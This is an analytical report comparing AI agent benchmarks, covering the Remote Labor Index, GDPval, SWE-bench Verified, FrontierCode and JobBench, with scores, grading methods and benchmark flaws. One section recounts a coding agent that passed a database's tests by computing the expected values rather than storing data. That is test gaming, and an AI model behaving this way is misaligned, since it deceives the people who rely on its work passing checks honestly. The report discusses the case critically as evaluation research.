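| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | Codex CLI with a critic, $50 per project |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | Claude Code with a critic, $50 per project |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code with a critic, $150 per project |

Early reports, such as Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's result as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the team had evaluated only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% implies that it succeeded on three of them.

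The best score was still 15.8% on 29 July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, which collects the leaderboard results, showed no newer score in November. The index therefore has no results yet for models released since the summer.

Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals. A claim about these 240 projects alone would not need one for sampling error, though graders can make mistakes and a second run might go differently. Most readers, however, want to know about freelance projects in general. If the 240 are a random sample of similar projects, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

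1.96 × √(0.158 × 0.842 / 240) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points, which gives Fable 5 a range of about 11% to 20%. Its lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be luck. Opus 4.6's lead of four projects over Manus could easily be.

### Better models or a better setup

Agents were much more restricted at launch than in 2026. The computer-use scaffold, which let a model operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard, limited sessions to one hour by default. Brand and Burnham note that it came with little relevant software and suspect the first scores understated what the models could do. Agents without this scaffold had a command line and tools for generating images, speech and video. Videos made with these tools had the flaws of the video generator, such as garbled text.

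The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the setup for the three newest models. Each runs in its own developer's coding scaffold, with added control of the screen, on a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications. These include Blender for 3D work, FreeCAD for technical drawing and Kdenlive for video editing. The agent has up to 24 hours per project and can use a powerful graphics processor. When it finishes a draft, a second agent, the critic, opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the draft until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out.

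The spending limit also rose, from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A higher limit alone would probably have changed little at launch, because agents spent $2.34 on average and none reached $30. They mostly stopped because they considered the work finished or ran out of time. The critic gives an agent a reason to keep spending. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improves results but doesn't say by how much.

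Running an older model in the new setup would separate the two causes, but neither organisation has published such a result. Running Opus 4.6 again with a $50 limit would cost at most $12,000 in model fees and require about 140 hours of grading if graders worked as fast as they did at launch.

Opus 4.5 completed nine projects, after the team had extended the time limit and installed more software. Sonnet 4.5 had completed five under the old conditions. The extra time and software therefore did not produce a large jump by themselves, at least with models of that generation. The team added the critic and the new scaffolds later, so they could account for much of the increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8.

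Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 gives the clearest evidence of progress in the models, because both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it also costs more per token, and the Center for AI Safety set both limits so that few projects would reach them. Most of the increase from 8.3% to 15.8% therefore probably comes from the model. The sixfold increase since launch combines better models with better elicitation. Separating the two matters for forecasts, because an elicitation fix such as correcting a one-hour time limit can raise scores only once, but it hardly matters to a client who wants to use an agent today.

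Even the new setup may understate what agents can do. Photoshop and Fusion 360, which many professionals use, do not run on Linux, so agents have to work with free alternatives.

### The automated judge

Grading 240 projects by hand is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its graders with an AI agent. This judge opened and inspected both deliverables in real applications, then decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The team adjusted the judge's acceptance threshold using four older agents (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max) until it passed about as many of their deliverables as human graders had, which was 3.3% across the four. It then applied the same judge to two newer models.

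| Model | Human graders | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older agents | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people passed 15. It still ranked the models in a similar order to people, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but this covers only a handful of models.

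The Center for AI Safety attributes the failure to the judge's weak computer skills. In a project based on the apartment brief, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in 3D software and look at the geometry. Agents that have trouble using such software to do a project also have trouble using it to judge one.

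The team calibrated the judge by matching the overall pass rate, which may have hidden this weakness. A judge can match that rate while passing the wrong deliverables. Older agents often submitted work with visible faults, so even a superficial judge could reject most of it. Newer agents' work looks better, and more of it passes the same threshold whether or not a client could use it. A judge calibrated on Fable 5 might fail in the same way on its successors.

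Human graders face a milder version of this problem. At launch, they needed an average of only 11.4 minutes per evaluation because the errors in the agents' work were often obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer and graders to agree less often as the agents' work improves.

### Would a client hand over the whole project?

Most of these projects have an advantage over invented tasks because a client handed over the whole job and paid for the result, which shows that the work can be delegated to a person. Whether clients would give it to an agent is less certain, partly because the benchmark removes some of what they get from a freelancer. A client with a vague idea for a logo, for example, may be paying partly for the conversation that makes it clearer. The team rewrote every brief in a standard format, made sure it was complete, and told the agents not to ask questions.

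Cost matters too. As in GDPval's cost analysis, but with money in place of time, a client who tries an agent before hiring a freelancer gains on average only if

wP > A + R

where w is the agent's chance of success, P the freelancer's price, A the cost of running the agent and R the cost of checking its work. With Fable 5's 15.8% and the median price of $200, the left side is about $32. An attempt that used even a quarter of the $150 budget would cost more than that, before anyone had checked the files. At the mean price of $633, the client could spend about $100. A client who knew which projects suited the agent could do much better.

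The index's measure of savings, autoflation, is the percentage by which agents reduce the cost of completing all the projects. It uses the cheapest successful method for each project and leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so it gives the saving for a client who knows in advance which projects the agent will complete.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, offers early evidence from the marketplace itself. It reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. The shift could mean that clients now give some projects to AI, but it could also mean that they use AI for parts of a project and hire people for the rest.

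Readers have drawn very different conclusions from the index. In 2025, Scale AI took the 97.5% failure rate as evidence against fears of imminent, widespread automation. In July 2026, Clark cited the new scores to argue that AI systems are gaining economically useful abilities faster than people can find new advantages over them. The rise shows that agents can now finish some commissioned work that they could not finish before. Neither score estimates the share of remote work that agents can take over, because the filters excluded work ranging from routine writing to jobs that depend on other people. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people at work the index leaves out.

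## Why GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index

In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval. It completed 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable digital work, and both count a result as a success if people judge it at least as good as a professional's. Counting ties as successes is not the main reason for the gap, since GPT-5.2 won 49.8% of its GDPval comparisons outright.

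The two results are close to a natural experiment, because the model stays the same while the benchmark changes. But the benchmarks differ in at least five ways that could affect the score, and the comparison alone cannot show which of them matter. Other results put rough limits on how much some of these differences could affect the scores.

### How comparable the two runs are

GPT-5.2 ran at different reasoning-effort settings on the two benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists the GDPval setting as "heavy", the highest available in ChatGPT Pro. Brand and Burnham list it as "xhigh", the top setting for developers. Scale Labs reports two results for the Remote Labor Index: six projects at medium effort and five at an unspecified default.

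| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Heavy | Medium |
| Spending limit | None reported | $30 per project |
| Median human time | 5 hours (public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Typical result | One file, often an office document | Several files, often multimedia |
| Grading | Blind, over an hour per comparison | Not blind, about 11 minutes |

Six successes in 240 projects are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%, so chance can't explain the 68-percentage-point gap.

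### Scaffold, software and effort

GPT-5.2 may have had a worse setup on the index, where agents need to operate design software. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the index in two scaffolds, and it completed four projects from a command line but only two when it could also control a desktop. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues report that the general prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by five points also made the agent look at its own files in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and that serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%.

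The later result for GPT-5.5 gives a better idea of how much the setup could explain. With high reasoning effort and the improved 2026 setup, GPT-5.5 completed 6.25% of the projects. If GPT-5.2 would have done no better under the same conditions, the improved setup and the difference in reasoning effort together could have added at most about four percentage points to its score, or about eight allowing for sampling error. This limit doesn't cover the effect of software that neither model had, such as Photoshop.

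### The graders' standard

The Remote Labor Index's standard, as worded, is arguably more lenient than GDPval's. Work passes on the index if a reasonable client would accept it, while a usable file loses on GDPval whenever the grader prefers the professional's version. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses on GDPval considered about 71% of those deliverables at least acceptable, and counting them as successes would raise its score from 39% to roughly 82%. Grading GDPval only on acceptability would therefore probably widen the gap between scores on the two benchmarks.

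In practice, the index's graders may be stricter. They know which deliverable the agent made, and their training covers common faults in AI-generated work. They also stop grading and fail a project as soon as they find a critical flaw, so one unusable file can cause an otherwise good submission to fail.

The Center for AI Safety's failed automated judge was lenient, so its results give a rough idea of the effect of more forgiving grading. It passed only 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, more than 50 points below GPT-5.2's GDPval score, even though GPT-5.5 is a newer model and had a better setup. A human grader could be more lenient than that judge, but most of the gap probably comes from the tasks.

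### Length

The most obvious difference between the tasks is length. GDPval tasks average about 7 hours, and Remote Labor Index tasks average about 29. This may explain the gap in scores, since GDPval win rates at launch fell as tasks got longer.

But the two sets of tasks overlap considerably in length. Three quarters of GDPval's public tasks take 10 hours or less. If project lengths on the index follow the log-normal curve described earlier, about 46% of its projects, or roughly 110, are also that short. GPT-5.2 completed six projects. Even if all six were short, its success rate on the short projects would be only about 5%.

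The Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long they took humans and found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. This analysis became informative only once newer models had enough successes, so we can't infer much about GPT-5.2 specifically from it. Still, together with the overlap, it makes length alone a weak explanation for the gap in scores.

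### Invented and real tasks

Most of the index's projects came from paying clients, and real projects may contain awkward requirements that benchmark writers wouldn't think to invent. After looking at the index's public projects, Brand and Burnham concluded that these projects take people so long because multimedia work involves many fiddly details.

GPT-5.2 can do well on real freelance jobs even though it fails nearly everything on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI reports that it scored 74.6% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance software jobs. OpenAI omitted 40 of the 237 problems because they didn't run on its systems, but the score would still be about 62% if the model had failed all of them. SWE-Lancer uses software tests to check solutions, so this score isn't directly comparable with those on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

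How the projects were selected probably matters more than whether they are real. The Remote Labor Index left out most writing, partly because models could already do much of it, whereas Brand and Burnham describe GDPval's tasks as mostly research and writing.

### Office files and multimedia

The last explanation, the type of output, has the best support of the five but needs some refinement. GPT-5.2 was probably much better at producing documents and spreadsheets than 3D models and animations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that models did best on GDPval in discrete projects whose context fits in a prompt, including much of the work of software developers, editors and grant managers.

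File format alone does not predict success, though. The Decoder reports that when GDPval launched, plain text was the weakest format, with GPT-5 winning only 22% of comparisons, while Claude Opus 4.1 matched professionals in a mixed category of less common formats. Several early successes on the Remote Labor Index were multimedia projects. For example, Manus made two Halloween advertisements that graders accepted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 built an interactive map of world happiness scores.

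An image generator can produce most of an advertisement in one step, and code can produce a map. The projects that agents failed often needed many parts that fit together. The apartment redesign described earlier requires at least 27 files, whereas the median GDPval task requires one. If an agent got each file right 71% of the time and the files were independent, its chance of getting k files right would be

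0.71ᵏ

which is already down to about 3% for ten files. This overstates the effect, since an agent that has modelled a bathroom correctly can easily render it from three angles. It would also predict more failures on longer projects if those have more files, which is not what the Center for AI Safety found.

Another reason, according to Mazeika and colleagues, is that agents often could not check their own work. To notice that a game is dull or that a house changes shape between views, an agent has to play the game or compare the pictures. A spreadsheet is easier to check because the agent can read its formulas and recalculate the totals. The difficulty of checking depends on the scaffold as well as the type of output, since better tools for viewing and using files would make checking easier. GPT-5.5's result suggests that tools alone were not enough at the time.

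### Two incompatible ceilings

OpenAI took the GDPval score as evidence that GPT-5.2 was its first model that "performs at or above a human expert level" on tasks like these. A reader who extended that claim to professional work in general might conclude that the model could handle jobs of up to around a day, since it succeeded on well over half of tasks with a median length of five hours. Its Remote Labor Index score would suggest that it could do almost no freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from similar scores that most economically valuable remote work was still far beyond agents' capabilities.

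GPT-5.2's 71% on GDPval doesn't show how long a task the model can complete, because the score is an average and OpenAI published no breakdown by task length. The model could have won nearly all the short tasks and lost most of the long ones. The score also doesn't show whether the model can gather the material for a task and decide what to produce, because someone else had already done both.

The 2.5% is not a reliable upper limit either. An agent can fail 97.5% of a mixed set of projects and still be reliable at one kind that is rare in the set, such as separating vocals from a backing track. Human hours can't be used to rank the six successes by difficulty, because they do not predict failure on the index. The two scores are compatible because they measure performance on different work. Estimating a ceiling from them would require knowing which features make a task hard for an agent, then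 finding where along those features the success rate falls below half.

### Epoch AI's reading

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reviewed both benchmarks for Epoch AI, along with APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks. They expected progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but argued that even very high scores would indicate a shift towards delegating isolated tasks to AI rather than the automation of whole jobs.

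Large gains on GDPval have not always come with large gains on the Remote Labor Index. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the GDPval score rose from 38.8% to 70.9%, while the number of completed projects on the index rose from four to six. A forecaster relying on GDPval would have expected a much bigger change in freelance work. Scores on the index rose later, and Scale Labs now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% (51 projects) and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% (50), ahead of Fable 5's 15.8% in July.

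GDPval is the best test of what high scores mean, because models have come closest to saturating it. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists an official score of 84.9% from April 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI later tried six newer models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. This supports the claim that high scores do not imply automated jobs, at least for one research organisation.

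The evidence for a shift towards delegation is thinner. When GPT-5.2 came out, OpenAI said the average user of its business product reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. That is roughly a tenth of an eight-hour day, at a time when the best published GDPval scores were just under 50%. These are users' own estimates, and users could have saved the time by working alongside the AI rather than handing over whole tasks.

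Brand and Burnham's conclusion also fits GDPval better than the Remote Labor Index. A GDPval task is one part of an employee's job, but self-contained projects like those in the index can be most of what a freelancer sells. Brand and Burnham consider the index's tidy briefs more realistic for freelancers than for office workers. If agents could complete nearly all such projects, many clients would have little reason to hire someone for them, even if a person were still needed to discuss vague requirements. For some freelancers, a very high score would therefore indicate something closer to automation than the general conclusion implies.

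### An experiment that would separate the causes

The two benchmarks overlap enough to test directly why their scores differ. GDPval includes work by film editors and audio technicians, and the Remote Labor Index includes presentations, market research and contract law. Researchers could take office tasks and multimedia tasks from each benchmark and match them by human hours and number of files. One model would attempt all of them with the same scaffold, software, reasoning effort and budget. The same graders, without knowing who made each deliverable, would say whether they preferred the agent's or the human's and whether a client would accept the agent's.

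If scores were similar on matched tasks from both sources but much lower on multimedia tasks, output type would explain most of the gap. If the index's tasks were still harder within each output type, the cause would be where the tasks came from or how they were selected. Repeating part of the test with a weaker scaffold would measure the effect of setup. The effect of the grading standard could be measured by comparing the graders' two answers. About 40 tasks in each of the four groups would usually be enough to distinguish a 30% success rate from 60%.

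The Remote Labor Index has only ten public tasks, which is too few for this, so OpenAI would have to cooperate with the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which hold the private projects. A cheaper first step would be for each team's graders to judge 50 of the other's existing deliverables, which would require no new agent runs.

Nobody appears to have published either experiment. The closest results come from tests that changed one factor within a single benchmark, such as running GPT-5 with two different scaffolds on the Remote Labor Index or with shortened prompts on GDPval.

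## SWE-bench Verified: repairs taken from open-source software

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rely on people to judge the results, which is slow and expensive. Programming tasks can be graded more cheaply because many software projects already have automatic tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses those tests to grade agents' attempts at repairs that open-source developers have already made. Scores on a 500-task version, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and advised other companies to do the same.

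### From a merged change to a task

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, mostly on GitHub. A user who finds a fault describes it in a post called an issue. A developer then proposes a change to the code (a pull request), and one of the project's maintainers decides whether to merge it. Every SWE-bench task comes from an issue that developers resolved this way in one of 12 Python projects.

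OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the tasks. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the repair, and edits the code. The edited code must then pass two sets of the project's tests, none of which the agent sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the real repair, so they show whether the agent has broken anything else.

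One task is to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, that let usernames end in an invisible line break. The developers fixed it by changing the end of a search pattern in two places. Many of the tasks are small. In a sample that METR (2026) studied, the original repairs changed about 17 lines on average.

These tasks are good examples of work that people delegate, because someone wanted each repair and a maintainer accepted the result. They are a weaker sample of programming in general, because two projects supply more than half of the original benchmark. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 850 of its 2,294 tasks from Django and 386 from SymPy, a mathematics library.

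### What the screening added and removed

The original benchmark underrated models because some issues were too vague to show what the developers wanted, some tests required details missing from the issue, and others failed only because of how the testers had set up the computer. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks to check that the issue was clear and the tests were appropriate. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the number of reviewers at 93.

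After this screening, a failure was more likely than before to reflect the agent's limits rather than a flaw in the task. But the screening also deliberately removed unclear requests, which are a normal part of a programmer's work. SWE-bench's collection method had already excluded faults that nobody fixed and changes that came without suitable tests.

SWE-bench Verified also leaves out much of the work that surrounds a repair. The agent doesn't decide whether the issue is worth fixing, discuss possible designs with other developers, review anyone else's code or ask the person who reported the fault what they meant. All the code is public, whereas a company's private code may depend on internal tools and habits absent from any model's training data. A high score is most directly evidence that an agent can repair clearly described faults in well-tested Python libraries, which is valuable but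 far from all of software engineering.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, which was slow by earlier standards. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found.

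The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the sample, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular way of writing the repair. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for features that the issue did not mention. The remaining flawed tasks, 5.1% of the sample, had miscellaneous problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to include the types that programmers have noted in their code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developers chose that doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check its work. A SymPy task has tests that are too wide. The original change fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent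 is shown only one.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier, when it considered the error rate relatively low. By September 2026, Epoch AI's page on the benchmark carried the label "Flawed". If no agent could pass the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, an agent without it could score at most about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

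### Tasks that models had seen before

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. These make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had improved over the previous six months. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. It had apparently learned about the repair from its training data.

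OpenAI then tested for such memorization more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, original repair and tests for each task, and let it prompt another model for up to 15 turns to find out what that model had memorized. It tested a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. Given only the identifier of the username task, Gemini produced the new search pattern and the correct line numbers.

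This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions, but OpenAI doesn't say how many points this added to their scores. A model that recalls a repair under persistent questioning may not use it when trying to fix the code. The `edit_only` case is more informative because the model recalled the information while working on the task.

Memorised solutions are especially useful when tests are too narrow. An agent that has seen the original repair knows the function name the tests expect, while an equally capable agent that hasn't seen it must guess. Scores on such tasks can therefore reflect exposure to the benchmark more than skill.

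Once a model has finished training, testers can do little about what it remembers. Epoch AI blocks internet access during the test and deletes the later history of each repository, but these measures only stop an agent from looking up the human solution.

OpenAI had a competitive interest, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But the faulty tests are public, so anyone can check OpenAI's examples. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken.

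### The database that stored nothing

OpenAI's audit examined tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to miss tests that accept faulty work. Such tests are most likely to be among the tasks that models appear to solve.

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts an extreme case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described. A coding agent made a simple database roughly six times faster, and the new version passed its tests, but it no longer stored data. The agent had noticed that the test values followed a predictable pattern, so the new version calculated each expected value when the test requested it.

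Stoica and his colleagues distinguish two gaps that can cause this sort of failure. The requirement gap is what people want from a program but leave out of its written requirements. In this case, nobody had written that a database must keep whatever its users put into it. The model gap is the difference between test conditions and real use, where people store values that no formula can reconstruct. Random test data would have exposed this particular trick, but the requirement would still have been missing.

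The same trick would be harder on SWE-bench, because the agent can't see the tests used to score it. But an issue rarely lists everything a maintainer expects from a repair, and the tests check for only some of the ways a repair could go wrong. A person who read the database's code would soon have noticed that it saved nothing, so an obvious way to check SWE-bench's scores is to have people read the repairs.

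### Would the maintainers merge it?

METR asked four maintainers to review 296 changes written by AI agents. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they would in their normal work, and said whether they would merge each one.

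The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, without being told whether a person or an agent had written each change. All 47 had previously been merged, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as a measure of how much reviewers' decisions vary, and divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. An agent with a 34% acceptance rate therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

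With this adjustment, the maintainers' verdict was on average 24 percentage points below the score from the automatic tests. Without it, the difference was 35 points. These two gaps together imply the following averages for the five models:

| | Agents' changes | Original human repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | about 58% | 100% |
| Maintainers would merge | about 23% | 68% |
| Maintainers would merge, adjusted | about 33% | 100% |

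METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. Based on the averages in the table, the share is a little over 40%.

Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke different code or did not properly fix the fault, despite passing every test. They also estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge. Counting everything above 80% as a success left a gap of about the same size, so missing finishing touches did not explain most of the failures.

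The tests seldom erred by rejecting valid repairs. METR had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid repair for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI looked at the tasks where it expected problems, and METR's sample was small and not random.

The size of the gap is less certain than METR's margins of error suggest, because METR calculated them as if the 68% acceptance rate for human repairs were exact. That rate comes from 47 repairs, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%. Across that range, an agent with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had a single reviewer, so it is unclear whether its gap reflects the project's standards or the reviewer's.

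METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments, and the original repairs had already been revised this way. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, on old issues whose solutions they may have recognised. They also had to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

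The maintainers' verdict is more useful for deciding what to delegate, because someone has to take responsibility for the code after the agent finishes. How success is judged also affects estimates of the capability ceiling. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts.

### FrontierCode: writing the maintainer's standards into the test

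METR's method needs a maintainer for every new batch of changes. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to collect maintainers' judgement once and reuse it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of its FrontierCode benchmark, for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The request to the agent is about a third as long as in SWE-bench Pro and comes with the project's rules on testing and style.

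Each task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a change must meet for the maintainer to merge it, and the others cover qualities such as readability. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks test whether the agent changed files it should have left alone, and whether the tests it wrote fail on the old code, as they should. A language model judges style. It can also adapt the tests to the agent's choice of names, which would prevent failures like the one in the pylint task. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted share of the points.

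One example requires a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints every warning in a program to the error stream. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and then sent the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is identical, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the first line will end up in a different place from the rest. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed.

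Like the narrow tests that OpenAI criticised, this blocker rejects working code over a detail that the request did not specify, but there is a reason for it beyond what the original developers happened to write. It is hard to know whether other maintainers would refuse the change over it. METR's reviewers turned down 32% of repairs that their own projects had once merged.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a careful developer would infer from the request and the code. For example, if a user reports a fault in one part of a program and a similar part has the same fault, the agent should fix both. The benchmark therefore restores some of the vagueness that SWE-bench Verified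 screened out.

At its release, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave Fable 5.2 the best score so far, 49.1%. It would be easy to read this as the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, but the score also reflects the quality of the changes that pass:

score = share of changes that pass all blockers × average score of those changes

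A change that passes all the blockers can earn at most 100% of the points, so Fable 5.2 must have passed them all in at least 49.1% of its attempts. If its passing changes earned 80% of the points on average, it would have passed all the blockers in about 61% of attempts.

### A benchmark from a company that sells coding agents

Cognition sells Devin and develops its own models, so it has a commercial interest in how people see this market. It has used FrontierCode in its marketing, for instance to promote the arrival of Claude Fable 5 in Devin. It would benefit from high scores for its products, but also from the impression that programming agents still need a lot of improvement. The announcement of version 2.0 opens with the statement that the problem is "far from solved".

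There is no sign that Cognition designed the new version to favor its own model. SWE-2's score fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, one of the largest drops among the eight models Cognition compared, and its rank fell from third to sixth. FrontierCode can also reveal specific weaknesses, such as the mixed use of `LOG_WARNING`, that any programmer can assess without trusting the company.

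It is much weaker evidence of how close agents are to doing a programmer's work, because Cognition chose how hard the tasks would be. The first version came with three overlapping sets of tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150, which implies about 87% on the 50 easiest. Cognition could have used any of these figures as the headline score, and none of them measures how often a working programmer meets tasks of each difficulty.

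Differences in scaffold also make models hard to compare. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info". The results come from Cognition's leaderboard, where models run in different scaffolds, including Devin, so a difference between two entries may be due to the scaffold rather than the model.

Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop future models from learning the solutions, which is sensible given what happened to SWE-bench Verified. But this also prevents outsiders from inspecting the criteria as OpenAI's reviewers inspected SWE-bench's tests. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of wrongly accepted solutions than on SWE-bench Pro, but that figure comes from Cognition's own analysis. An independent check could follow METR's design, with maintainers who didn't help write the criteria reviewing a mix of agents' passing changes and human-written ones.

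## JobBench: tasks workers say they want to hand over

JobBench, released in spring 2026, starts from a survey in which American workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their own duties. SWE-bench consists of repairs that somebody wanted done, but it doesn't show whether the programmers who made them would have preferred to give them to an agent. GDPval, which chooses tasks by wages, and the Remote Labor Index, which chooses them by what clients paid for, don't show this either.

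### The case against choosing tasks by value

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, argue that benchmarks based on economic value all measure which valuable deliverables an agent can produce on its own, which treats the agent as a substitute for the worker. They would rather measure how well agents do the work that workers want to hand over, so that a higher score means more help for workers. They present workers' preferences as a neglected second criterion and do not reject economic value altogether.

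The JobBench team (2026) write in their launch post that lawyers, reporters and biostatisticians give similar answers when asked what an agent should take over. They want to hand over tedious preparation, such as reconciling contradictory data, checking claims against records and tracing citations through cases. GDPval often supplies the result of this preparation along with the task. For reporters, the duty in the survey is checking reference materials for facts, but in the GDPval task that the team picked for comparison, the agent has to produce an edited article from a packet of sources that someone has already put together.

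If agents are much worse at the preparation than at the writing, a high GDPval score would overstate how much of the unwanted work they can take over.

### From a survey to 130 tasks

The WORKBank survey comes from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025). Between January and May 2025, more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted to hand over duties that O\*NET lists for their occupation. Li and colleagues selected occupations with an average rating above 3 and ranked them by total wages to arrive at 35, so economic value still influenced the choice. Within each occupation, they kept duties that also scored above 3 and that an agent could do digitally, with files the team could supply and results the team could grade.

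A score above 3 is a fairly lenient threshold, since 3 is the middle of the scale. If six workers rate a duty 4 and four rate it 2, the average is 3.2, even though four of the ten would rather keep it.

Experts hired through Upwork and Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, sketched a task for each chosen duty. AI tools then helped expand the sketches into full tasks with files and grading criteria. The main set has 65 tasks, and an easy set has another 65 that need no web search and have fewer conflicts between sources.

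In the reporter's task, an editor in Connecticut wants a front-page story on lead in drinking water. The agent gets the editor's email, a table of water tests, a state report on lead in children's blood, a factsheet about the water crisis in Newark, and notes from an interview with a doctor. It has to find national data on lead in blood and a federal factsheet online. It then writes a two-page pitch for the story, a workbook with three sheets of analysis, and a log with at least 15 entries, each recording a fact and the file it came from.

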